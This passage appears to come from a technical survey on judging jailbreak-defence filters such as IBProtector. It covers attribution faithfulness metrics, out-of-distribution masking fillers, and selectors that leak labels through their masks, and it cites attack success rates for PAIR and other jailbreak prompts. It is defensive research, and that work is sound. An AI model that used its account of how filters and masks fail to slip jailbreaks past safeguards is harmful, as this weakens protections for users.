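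*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) computes comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the normalised average on log-probabilities for six small models, the newest being Qwen3-1.7B. The paper's own attribution method scored better than or close to its rivals in most cases, but the evaluation used only seven prompts.

For jailbreaks, these scores share the drawback of ContextCite's attributions: a persona can seem important merely because it changes the wording of the reply.

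The original reply's log-probability also allows a broader test, which *f* alone can't provide. Besides removing the top-ranked parts, a researcher can remove random combinations of parts and check whether the attribution scores predict the results, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, ContextCite matched or beat competing methods, but its predictions became less accurate. They suggest this is because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Prompt masks mark tokens, so they probably have the same problem.

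A second choice for *f* is the probability that the reply doesn't open with a refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) uses the probability of "I" as the first token to represent refusal, although it removes internal features of the model instead of prompt tokens. Kumar and Ahuja also rely on the first token. They checked how often a model's first word was the same for a refused request and for the jailbreak version that succeeded. The first words rarely matched for most kinds of jailbreak, but they matched very often for a few. For those few, removing the entire jailbreak would change a first-token score very little.

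Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They had found that the probability of one particular token was too sensitive, often falling almost to zero after any edit. They use the Hellinger distance,

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = √( ½ Σᵥ (√*P*(*v*) − √*Q*(*v*))² ),

which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets that don't overlap. To save computation on longer replies, they measure it at every fifth token and average the results.

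The distance does not depend on what the tokens mean, so an edit that only changes the wording of a compliant reply can score higher than one that makes the model refuse. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 10 per cent. An edit that replaces every "Sure" with "Here" gives a distance of 0.95, while an edit that raises "Sorry" to 90 per cent and lowers "Sure" to 10 gives only 0.63.

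*Noiser* (2025) applies the two soft scores to language models and adds them to get a single faithfulness score. The sum is convenient for ranking methods, but a mask that does perfectly on one score and fails the other can get the same total as a mask that is mediocre on both. For jailbreak prompts, the first kind of mask often marks the request, while the second marks half of the wrapping.

The remaining choice is to generate new replies and judge them, which comes closest to measuring harmful compliance. Rezaee and colleagues do something similar for ordinary questions. They give the model only the selected sentences, or everything except those sentences, and one of their checks is whether the new reply still implies a chosen sentence from the original reply. A test of jailbreak masks could replace that check with a harmfulness judge and let *f* be the share of replies judged to be harmful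 compliance. Unlike the original reply's log-probability, this share would stay the same if the model gave the same help in different words.

### How many replies a score needs

A rate *p* estimated from *n* independent replies has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is at most 0.05 for 100 replies. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each the difference between two such rates, so their standard errors are at most √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The story's comprehensiveness of 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.24 to 0.46, which excludes zero and so is enough to show that the story matters.

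A sample of 100 replies per prompt is too small to show that the story matters more than the opening instruction. The story's comprehensiveness score is 0.35 and the instruction's is 0.30, but the standard error of that 0.05 difference is 0.07. With about 780 replies per prompt, the difference would be twice its standard error. The researcher would need about 1,500 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

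Averaging the scores over several steps multiplies the number of replies needed. Five removal steps, five keeping steps and the full prompt make eleven versions, or 1,100 replies at 100 per version. A test set of 120 jailbreak prompts would take 132,000 replies, and a judge would have to read each one.

Carton and colleagues and Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero, which biases the average upward when the rates come from sampling. If a mask has no effect and the compliance rate is near 50 per cent, random error will make about half of its measured drops positive and half negative. Setting the negative ones to zero would make the average over many such masks about 0.03 instead of 0. Researchers who sample replies should therefore keep the negative values.

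Scores based on probabilities avoid sampling error but aren't perfectly repeatable. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can shift slightly between runs on the same graphics processor, even when the generated text is identical.

Filter papers usually test many prompts with few replies each. This is an efficient way to estimate an average over prompts, but one reply with a particular mask and one without it are almost no evidence of what that mask does. If the model complies with a prompt 60 per cent of the time with or without the mask, a harmful reply will be followed by a harmless one in 24 per cent of pairs.

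### What a fall in attack success rate establishes

When a filter suppresses tokens and harmful answers become rarer, the fall in the attack success rate equals both the average comprehensiveness of the suppressed tokens and the average sufficiency score of the kept tokens, with harmful compliance as the outcome. A high sufficiency score is bad for an explanation but good for a filter, because it means the model no longer gives harmful help when it sees only the kept tokens.

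In explaining IBProtector, Liu and colleagues want the kept tokens to be sufficient for a different outcome, refusal. Suppose every reply to the invented prompt is either harmful help or a refusal. The model then refuses the full prompt 10 per cent of the time and R alone 98 per cent, so the ERASER formula gives R a sufficiency score for refusal of 0.10 − 0.98 = −0.88. The formula was built to explain the answer a model gave, but here the model mostly gave harmful help in response to the full prompt.

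A better baseline is how often the model refuses the plain request. The tester still has to know how the model responds to an empty prompt. Carton and colleagues found that a classifier of personal attacks labelled empty text "no attack", so a mask that kept no tokens was a perfectly sufficient explanation for that label. A chatbot that apologises for not understanding a meaningless prompt would create the same problem.

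Different claims about a filter therefore need different pairs of prompts:

| Claim | Prompts to compare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model needed the suppressed tokens in order to comply | Full prompt, and the same prompt without them but with the request intact | Harmful compliance |
| The suppressed tokens are enough to turn refusal into compliance | Plain request, and the request with those tokens added | Harmful compliance |
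| The kept tokens are enough for a refusal | Plain request, and the kept tokens alone | Refusal |
| The refusal depends on the kept tokens | Masked prompt, and the masked prompt with those tokens also removed | Refusal |

An attack success rate comes closest to the comparison in the first row, but only if the filter left the request readable. On Vicuna, IBProtector reduced the number of successful PAIR prompts from 105 to 23 out of 120. Between 82 and 97 prompts therefore went from succeeding to failing, while up to 15 may have gone the other way. The average comprehensiveness of the suppressed tokens was 0.68, as measured by the list of refusal phrases. This is good evidence that the edits together stopped most of the attacks.

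The score doesn't show which of the suppressed tokens mattered. If a mask removed the story, the opening instruction and twenty irrelevant words from the invented prompt, it would score the same 0.88 as a mask that removed only the story and the instruction. Sun limits this problem by having every method remove the same number of tokens, but a filter can suppress any number. A mask that removed the whole prompt would score slightly higher, at 0.90.

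## Choosing what replaces a removed token

To remove a token from a prompt, a researcher has to decide what to leave in its place. They can delete the token and close the gap, or replace it with a full stop, a random token or an embedding of zeros. Any of these can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's reaction to it may be arbitrary. If the model then stops complying, it may have lost something that made it comply, or it may be reacting to the unusual input.

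The measured drop is therefore a sum of two effects. Let *x* be the full prompt, *x̃* the damaged prompt, and *x*′ a fluent prompt that lacks the same content. Then

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*) = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)] + [*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x̃*)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, and the second is the effect of the damage. Cutting the story's sentences out of the invented prompt lowers harmful compliance from 0.90 to 0.55. If a filter instead overwrote the story with forty full stops and compliance fell to 0.20, the measured drop would be 0.70, and half of it would be due to the full stops.

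The problem is worst for masks that suppress scattered tokens, because deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text. Prompts with optimised attack strings are a partial exception, because the full prompt is already strange and deleting the whole string leaves a plain request.

### Damage or lost information

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each test photograph with an average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information had survived. The first classifier had failed because it had never seen such images.

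Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains a new classifier. They tested it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. When they retrained, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

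However, the retrained classifier is not the one the attribution method was supposed to explain. If two inputs carry the same information, the new classifier can learn to use the second after the researcher deletes the first, even if the original used only the first. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is. For a chatbot, training a new model for every mask would also take far too much computation.

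Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accepted that such inputs are a problem but thought the usual argument was too weak. They conceded that for one fixed model, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because replacing the tokens changed the output. A different model, trained on damaged inputs, might have reacted differently.

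Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But training doesn't teach a model how to handle kinds of input it never encounters, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain any of its answers, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token (a special marker for a missing word) and compares the outputs. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token, which never appeared in its sentiment training. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

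The concession is enough for a filter designer, who only needs the edit to stop the harmful answer. It is not enough for an auditor who wants to know what in the original prompt made the model comply, because the filter inserted full stops that were not in that prompt.

### Five replacement rules

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens from the input of two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa:

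- deleting the tokens
- replacing them with a mask token
- setting their embeddings to zero
- attention masking, which leaves the text alone but stops the model from reading the chosen tokens
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible words suggested by another language model

They trained each classifier with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Since they tested every replacement rule on the same removed tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the rule. Attention masking and mask tokens did best. On film-review sentences, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best rule.

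That last result shows a limit of using accuracy to measure how unfamiliar an input is, because a plausible substitute word can be familiar to a classifier and still lead it to the wrong answer. The success of mask tokens with BERT may not carry over to chatbots, because BERT's original training included many mask tokens. Liu and colleagues chose full stops for IBProtector partly because chatbots of the usual design have no truly meaningless token.

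Hase and colleagues then trained models on masked inputs as well as complete ones. They copied every example in each batch, randomly removed most of the copy's tokens, and kept the correct label. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and almost eliminated the differences between the rules. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

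It also changed the explanation scores. The table gives results, in percentage points, for the best masks a random search found on two datasets. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Score | Ordinary training | Training on masked inputs too |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ comprehensiveness | 55.8 | 31.6 |
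| BoolQ sufficiency | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| SNLI comprehensiveness | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI sufficiency | −1.5 | 15.4 |

On BoolQ, the effect of removing the selected tokens fell by more than 40 per cent once the model had been trained on masked inputs. On SNLI, a few tokens were enough to make the ordinary model slightly more confident than the whole input did, but this was not true of the model trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of tokens that drives a model's confidence to 1 or 0.

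The 24-point difference on BoolQ shouldn't all be treated as damage. A model that has to answer from a small random part of its input learns to use whatever clues remain, so it may depend less on any one set of tokens. The experiment shows that familiarity with masked inputs can change the scores a great deal, but not how much of the change comes from less damage and how much from the model learning to use its input differently.

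### Confident answers from meaningless remnants

A model can also keep the same answer when damage to its input should change it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, a model was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and asked how he had spent an investor's money. When the researchers cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

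This was typical of the three tasks, where the average remnant was between 1.5 and 2.3 words long. People scored 31.7 out of 100 for accuracy on the shortened questions about passages, compared with 80.6 on the full questions. People shown a remnant next to a version with randomly chosen words removed were split almost evenly on which they preferred.

A mask that kept only "did" would have a sufficiency score of −0.13, which is better than perfect, but "did" isn't a plausible reason for the answer. The passage was still in the input, so the model may have been picking out a likely answer with little regard to the question. If so, highlighting "did" doesn't show this fact about the model.

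Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about nonsense. They trained their models further to be uncertain about the remnants. After this training, the average remnant of a question about a passage was 4.97 words long, up from 2.27, and accuracy on complete questions didn't fall.

Scores can mislead when the text comes from an unfamiliar source, even before any tokens are removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained a classifier on Yelp reviews and tested one attribution method on it. Normalised comprehensiveness was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.23 on long film reviews. The score for randomly chosen tokens also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the higher figure does not show that the explanations were better. Jailbreak prompts are unusual text by design. Some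 of them stop working after almost any edit, so a high comprehensiveness score on such a prompt may show only that the attack is fragile.

### IBProtector with five different fillers

The tests in the last two sections used classifiers. For a jailbreak filter, the best evidence is in an appendix to the IBProtector paper, where Liu and colleagues replaced the suppressed tokens with five different fillers. The table shows results for PAIR's persuasive prompts and for ordinary trivia questions.

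| Filler | Vicuna: attacks that succeeded | Vicuna: questions answered | Llama-2: attacks that succeeded | Llama-2: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.5% | 97.8% | 67.5% | 98.7% |
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word marker | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |
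| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |

On Llama-2, the average comprehensiveness of the suppressed tokens was 0.51 with full stops, 0.66 with random tokens and 0.39 with spaces. An auditor who tried only random tokens would conclude that those tokens were behind nearly every successful attack. With spaces, more than two-fifths of the original successes would remain. (Liu and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new extractor for each filler. If they did, the masks may have differed as well.)

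Random tokens probably stop the model from answering some harmful requests by making them hard to understand, since they also stop it from answering many ordinary questions. Llama-2 answered 227 of the 230 ordinary questions with no filter, 223 when full stops replaced the removed tokens, and only 155 when random tokens did. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the random tokens made the input out-of-distribution.

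GPT-4's ratings of the same replies, from 1 for harmless to 5 for most harmful, support this reading. With random tokens, only 2 of Llama-2's 120 replies to PAIR counted as successful attacks, yet the average rating was 1.367, the highest for any filler. Together, the 120 replies scored about 44 points above the minimum. The two successes could have contributed at most 8 of those points, so at least 36 came from replies counted as refusals because they contained a listed refusal phrase. A confused reply could easily get a 2, the rating for replies that neither reject the request nor address it directly.

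Spaces show the opposite pattern. By the phrase list, 34 of the 120 attacks succeeded with spaces as the filler, but the average harm rating was only 1.158, or about 19 points above the minimum when summed over all 120. At least 15 of the 34 must therefore have received the lowest rating. On Llama-2, random tokens were much safer than spaces by the phrase list but slightly less safe by GPT-4's ratings.

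### A test that found no significant difference

Liu and colleagues concluded that the fillers "do not have a significant effect on defense performance". They based this on a Friedman test, which ranks the fillers on each measure and checks whether some rank consistently higher than others. The statistic was 3.09, with a *p*-value of 0.543.

The test had little chance of detecting the differences that matter here. The published average ranks match a ranking over 14 columns of results, seven for each model: six for attacks and one for the share of ordinary questions answered. Random tokens came first or joint first in seven of the twelve attack columns but last in both columns for ordinary questions. A filler that makes the model refuse more of everything ranks higher in the attack columns and lower in the ordinary-question columns, so the test partly cancels out the effect of damage.

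Leaving out the two columns for ordinary questions lowers the *p*-value to about 0.16, which is still not significant. One reason is that ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so the fall from 97.0 to 67.4 per cent of questions answered counts only as a move from second place to fifth. Another is that the test measures how consistent the order is across columns, and spaces were the second-best filler against PAIR on Vicuna but the worst on Llama-2. The columns also come from only two models, and several are different ratings of the same replies.

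Comparing the underlying counts makes it much clearer that the filler affected the results, at least on Llama-2. On that model, the gap between full stops and random tokens is 68 out of 230 ordinary questions, or about nine standard errors. The gap between random tokens and spaces against PAIR is 32 out of 120 prompts, or about six standard errors.

### A harmless question that became unclear

One of the paper's examples shows how damage can affect a single prompt. A user who makes creative content asks how to distribute it online so that a large audience can find it. The prompt came from PAIR, which presumably started with a harmful request, but the final wording contains nothing harmful. Without the filter, Llama-2 gives ordinary advice about platforms and search engines.

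IBProtector then replaces the words that ask for step-by-step guidance and one of the words for what the user wants to distribute. Llama-2 replies that the question "is not clear and could potentially be harmful", declines to give advice and suggests a clearer wording. This reply counts as a blocked attack because it contains "I cannot", which is on the phrase list. The original reply would probably have counted as a successful attack, because the printed part contains none of the listed phrases. The filter would therefore be scored as having blocked an attack, although neither reply was harmful.

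In another example, Llama-2 misread a broken word from the attack string as "risk" and replied that it couldn't provide a risk assessment. It had refused this prompt even without the filter. Damage to a prompt doesn't always confuse the model. In a third example, a trivia question about a fried cornmeal snack lost many of its words, but the reply still correctly named hush puppies.

Liu and colleagues set the default share of kept tokens at 0.5 partly because they knew that very sparse masks could lead a model to call a request unclear. The example about creative work shows that a prompt can become unclear even when most of its words remain. This is only one case, and they do not report how many of the blocked attacks were like it.

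### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several replacement rules. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deleting tokens with filling the gaps from other examples, using seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and four classification datasets. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and measured how often these preserved the model's answer better than random tokens did. With attention weights as the attribution method, changing the rule reversed the conclusion in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2 on a task like SNLI, the top-ranked tokens did better than random ones 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion and 42.6 per cent with filled gaps. On long film reviews, the same model scored higher with filled gaps.

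Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacement rules and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Their full procedure takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score, mostly because of the random comparisons. Agreement is weak evidence if the rules do similar damage, as replacing tokens with full stops and with exclamation marks probably does. Tokens taken from other examples can introduce new content, which in a jailbreak test might include harmful words.

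Fluent rewrites avoid most of the visible damage. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained editor models to fill the gaps with natural text. They counted an edited sentence as out-of-distribution if the target model found it less likely than 99 per cent of the original sentences. For a small instruction-following version of Gemma, with gradient lengths used to choose the tokens, the shares were:

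| Replacement rule | Inputs counted as out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Unknown-word marker | 97.5% |
| Attention masking | 80.9% |
| Deletion | 19.9% |
| Fluent edits by three editor models | 1.4% to 8.3% |

Deletion did much worse, at 81.4 per cent, when another attribution method chose the tokens. For a version of Gemma trained on the classification task, the share was below 3 per cent with every rule. Results from task-specific classifiers, such as those of Hase and colleagues, may therefore understate the problem for chatbots.

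Rewriting requires another capable model, which can take a lot of compute for long prompts, and the new text is not neutral. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained their editors to reverse the classifier's answer, such as by turning praise into criticism. This can show that the answer depends on what those words are, but not what would happen without them. In a jailbreak, a new story might itself affect compliance, since Zhang and colleagues found that adding one word naming a literary style could lower refusals by about 19 points. A tester would need several rewrites of each part, all with the harmful request unchanged.

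Attention masking adds no new words, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a chatbot they reach only through a website. It also seems less suitable for models that generate text than for classifiers. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 the single word "the" in a later position, with nothing before it. The model's top prediction was "the" again. GPT-2's training had always included all the words before the one being predicted, so the model had never learned to handle such gaps.

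Vafa and colleagues fixed this by training GPT-2 further on text with random words missing, which didn't harm its predictions on complete text. They also trained two small models to predict whether a string of 17 digits contained more 0s or 1s. Both did equally well on complete strings, so tests on complete inputs couldn't tell them apart. But when most of the digits were missing, only the model whose training included incomplete strings gave suitably uncertain predictions.

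*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines training on random masks with a limit on how much a test may remove, so that the test inputs resemble the training inputs. It needs only one extra round of training for all attribution methods, whereas remove-and-retrain needs a new model for each. The limit is a drawback when a long passage causes the model to comply, because a test that may remove only ten tokens at a time can't remove a whole forty-token story.

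Any such training also changes the model, and Basu and Chakraborty argue that an audit should test the model people actually use. For jailbreaks, someone also has to choose the right reply to a masked prompt. Training the model to refuse would teach it the behaviour the test is supposed to measure, and training it to comply would make it more dangerous. Using only harmless prompts avoids both problems but might still change when the model refuses.

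Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, leave the image classifier unchanged and multiply its confidence in each altered image by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how normal the image looks. This suits the problem that Feng and colleagues found, in which models answer nonsense confidently. But applied directly to a jailbreak removal test, it would lower the compliance figure for damaged prompts even further, making the removed tokens seem more important than they were. The method also needs a reliable detector of unusual inputs.

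An auditor's most practical check may be to mask matched harmless prompts. In the invented prompt, the auditor would replace the harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, keep the story and the opening instruction, and suppress the same positions with the same filler. If the model still answers the harmless version, the damage from masking alone doesn't stop it from replying. If its answer rate falls from 98 to 60 per cent, confusion could account for much of the fall in harmful compliance too. Chen and colleagues ran a rough version of this check and found that IBProtector made Llama-2 refuse a third of harmless prompts, but they didn't match those prompts to the jailbreaks.

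This check works on the unmodified model without access to its internals, but someone has to write a matching harmless prompt for every jailbreak prompt and run both. The match will also be imperfect, because a model may guess the meaning of an unclear harmless question but refuse an equally unclear one that contains an alarming word.

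## When the mask carries the answer instead of explaining it

Suppose an extractor learns to recognise jailbreak prompts and replaces every second token in them with a full stop, but leaves all other prompts alone. If it recognises 98 per cent of jailbreak prompts, and the model never gives harmful help in response to a prompt masked this way, an attack success rate of 80 per cent falls to about 1.6 per cent. That would be far better than IBProtector's published results against PAIR. The model's answers to ordinary questions would hardly change, so testing it on those questions would not reveal this behaviour.

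These masks would contain no information about which tokens made the model comply. On the invented prompt, they would lower harmful compliance from 0.90 to 0, the highest possible comprehensiveness. But the score would be the same if the extractor blanked the odd-numbered tokens instead of the even-numbered ones, although the two masks have no suppressed token in common. The extractor has already classified the prompt as "refuse" or "answer", and the gaps only transmit that result to the target model.

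### Models that select words and then predict

Researchers met this problem years before anyone built prompt filters. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two models together to rate beers from written reviews. The first model selects words from a review, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. If *z*ₜ is 1 when the first model selects word *t* and 0 otherwise, training minimises

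(prediction error)² + *λ*₁ Σₜ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

This favours accurate predictions from a few words in unbroken phrases. The training data don't include labels for which words to select. On beer reviews whose sentences people had labelled by topic, 96.3 per cent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention-based method that selected about as many words.

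Those figures measure plausibility. The case for faithfulness is that the second model reads only the selected words, so its prediction must depend on them. But two models trained together can develop a code, so the prediction may depend on which words are selected and not on what they mean.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The selection is short and predicts the label perfectly, but it explains nothing. The researchers call this degeneration, and they found a likely case in beer reviews. Under a tight length limit, the 2016 design tended to select colour words such as "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4 per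 cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that read the whole text.

Their remedy, complement control, adds a third model that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector pays a penalty unless this third model does worse than the second by a set margin. They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to match. On short reviews of appearance, where a model reading everything was 87.1 per cent accurate, the results were:

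| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicts the label first left out words that were more informative than those left out by a random selection, so it missed much of the real evidence. It still looks almost perfect when judged by the selected words alone. Complement control corrected most of the problem and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

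### EVAL-X and what it misses

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, a jointly trained selector with a penalty on size does best by selecting at most one feature. The position of that feature then gives away the label. They also trained an existing method, L2X, to select a single pixel from 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The second model, which saw only that pixel, identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. A prompt filter has less to encode, because it only has to signal "refuse" or "answer" rather than one of ten digits.

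To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images in which each pixel is hidden or kept by a coin flip. Because the gaps are random, EVAL-X can't learn to connect a pattern of gaps with a label. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, scored 86.7 per cent on the same test. It trains its selector with a predictor that also learned from random gaps. Remove-and-retrain would not detect the code, because a model retrained on the masked images can learn it too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same criticism of retrained evaluators.

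A selector can also use an input without marking it. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart injury. An abnormal result makes heart scans the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal one might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the blood test to choose the relevant image, then mark only the image. In three artificial datasets with such an input, L2X marked it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and REAL-X marked it in all of them. A prompt extractor could similarly detect a jailbreak from one odd phrase and then suppress other tokens.

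EVAL-X has its own weakness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited it in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with a simple selector for film reviews. The selector takes the label a model predicted and picks the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. It uses no other information about the model. EVAL-X was 83.7 per cent accurate on these words, compared with the model's 92.5 per cent on whole reviews. The selector narrowly passed, because Hsia and colleagues counted it as detected only if accuracy dropped by more than a tenth. When it picked 100 words, the gap almost vanished.

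EVAL-X checks only whether the selected words are evidence for the label. They are, but the model may not have relied on them. A prompt extractor that marked typical jailbreak vocabulary would also pass. The extractor that blanks every second token would probably pass too, because half the words of a harmful request are often enough to show what it is about, and the evaluator has been trained on text with random gaps.

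### Highlights chosen after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in existing systems by training a classifier on the mask alone, without the text. On film reviews, this classifier predicted the decision of a system of the 2016 design 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For FRESH, a system that trains its selector and predictor separately, the figure was 54.2 per cent. They caution that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern. The mask also reveals the length of the review, which may account for some of the result.

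They describe another failure that involves no code. A selector reads a film review that mentions Iran and in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film was so short. It classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the review as negative, and a reader sees a sensible highlight that had nothing to do with the selector's classification. The system was supposed to select words and then predict from them, but the selector in effect made the prediction first.

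Jacovi and Goldberg propose making that order explicit. The model first makes a decision from the full text, then a selector looks for words that support it, and finally the model reads only those words to check whether it reaches the same decision. The selector can't influence the decision because it runs afterward. The selected words are then evidence for the decision, but they may not include everything the model used.

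For a jailbreak, this would mean letting the target model reply to the full prompt and then searching for parts of the prompt that still produce harmful compliance. If a part passes when the model complies more than half the time, the request (R) in the invented prompt would pass with either the story (F) or the opening instruction (O). An auditor would learn that adding either one to the request is enough, which is true and useful. IBProtector's masks, by contrast, are meant to change the model's reply.

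### What IBProtector's divergence term constrains

IBProtector's divergence term penalises masks for changing the target model's predictions. It is meant partly to stop masks from encoding the answer, and Liu and colleagues write that it does.

The target model is frozen, so it can't learn a private meaning for a pattern of gaps, as the second model in the 2016 design could. But it doesn't need to if it already tends to refuse damaged prompts, because the extractor then only has to learn when to damage them. The training examples make this easy. The jailbreak prompts all began as harmful requests and the ordinary prompts were all trivia questions, so the first few words would often be enough to tell them apart.

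The divergence term does penalize a mask that damages everything. For a trivia question, the expected reply is an ordinary answer, and a mask that changed the model's predictions would raise the loss. This probably helps explain why the model still answered almost all the trivia questions in the original tests.

On jailbreak prompts, the term is a much weaker constraint, because it partly favours the compliance that the filter is meant to prevent. The term also has little effect after the first few words of the expected refusal, since the model will probably keep refusing whether or not the prompt is masked.

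More fundamentally, the divergence term compares only outputs, so blanking every second token gets the same penalty as blanking just the story if both lead to the same predictions. The compactness and continuity losses don't favour the more informative mask either, since keeping each token by coin toss carries no penalty. Liu and colleagues varied the weights of those losses and the default share of kept tokens, but not the divergence term, so their experiments don't show whether it reduces signalling.

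The printed examples suggest that the real extractor was more selective than random blanking. In one prompt with an optimised string, the mask left the harmful request almost whole and put nearly all the gaps in the string. In a persona prompt, the gaps were in both the persona and the request, but the mask kept most of an agreeable opening sentence that the prompt had dictated. Vicuna refused both prompts. The first mask fits the idea that the filter removes what made the model comply, but the second fits it poorly.

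### Masks that work on other models

Liu and colleagues give another argument that their masks pick out harmful content. They trained an extractor on Vicuna-13B and used it to mask PAIR prompts for six other models, including Llama-2, Mistral-7B and GPT-4. The masks also made attacks on these models less successful, while SmoothLLM's random edits did little. They infer that the extractor had kept harmful information that any well-trained model could recognise.

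The filter also worked on prompts from three attack programs that were not used in its training. It cut the attack success rate from 88.6 to 18.9 per cent for Vicuna and from 29.0 to 0.7 per cent for Llama-2. However, three of the six rival defences did slightly better on Vicuna by GPT-4's harmfulness ratings.

Alternatively, the masks may damage prompts in a way that makes many models refuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fillers may be out-of-distribution for other target models. A chatbot that refuses prompts because they contain stray full stops would also inflate the usual scores for a mask. Hsia and colleagues produced this inflation deliberately in a film-review classifier by adding a detector that recognised masked reviews and changed the classifier's confidence in them. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy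 on complete reviews stayed the same.

Both readings predict that the masks will work on other models, so their success there doesn't favor either one. The failure of SmoothLLM counts somewhat against the rival reading, since it shows that not every kind of damage to a prompt works. But SmoothLLM edits characters, while IBProtector replaces tokens with full stops, and models may react differently to the two. Results on harmless prompts would help more, but Liu and colleagues report only attack success rates for the six other models. In the later test by Chen and colleagues, IBProtector made both Llama-2 and Vicuna refuse about a third of harmless prompts, as the rival reading would predict.

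Both readings can be partly true, because the mask can leave a recognisable request in a prompt that also looks damaged. Under either reading, success on other models doesn't show why any one of them complied. The extractor takes only the prompt as input, so apart from random sampling it produces the same mask whether the prompt then goes to Vicuna or GPT-4. If the two models complied for different reasons, the mask couldn't correctly explain both.

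### Four extractors with similar results

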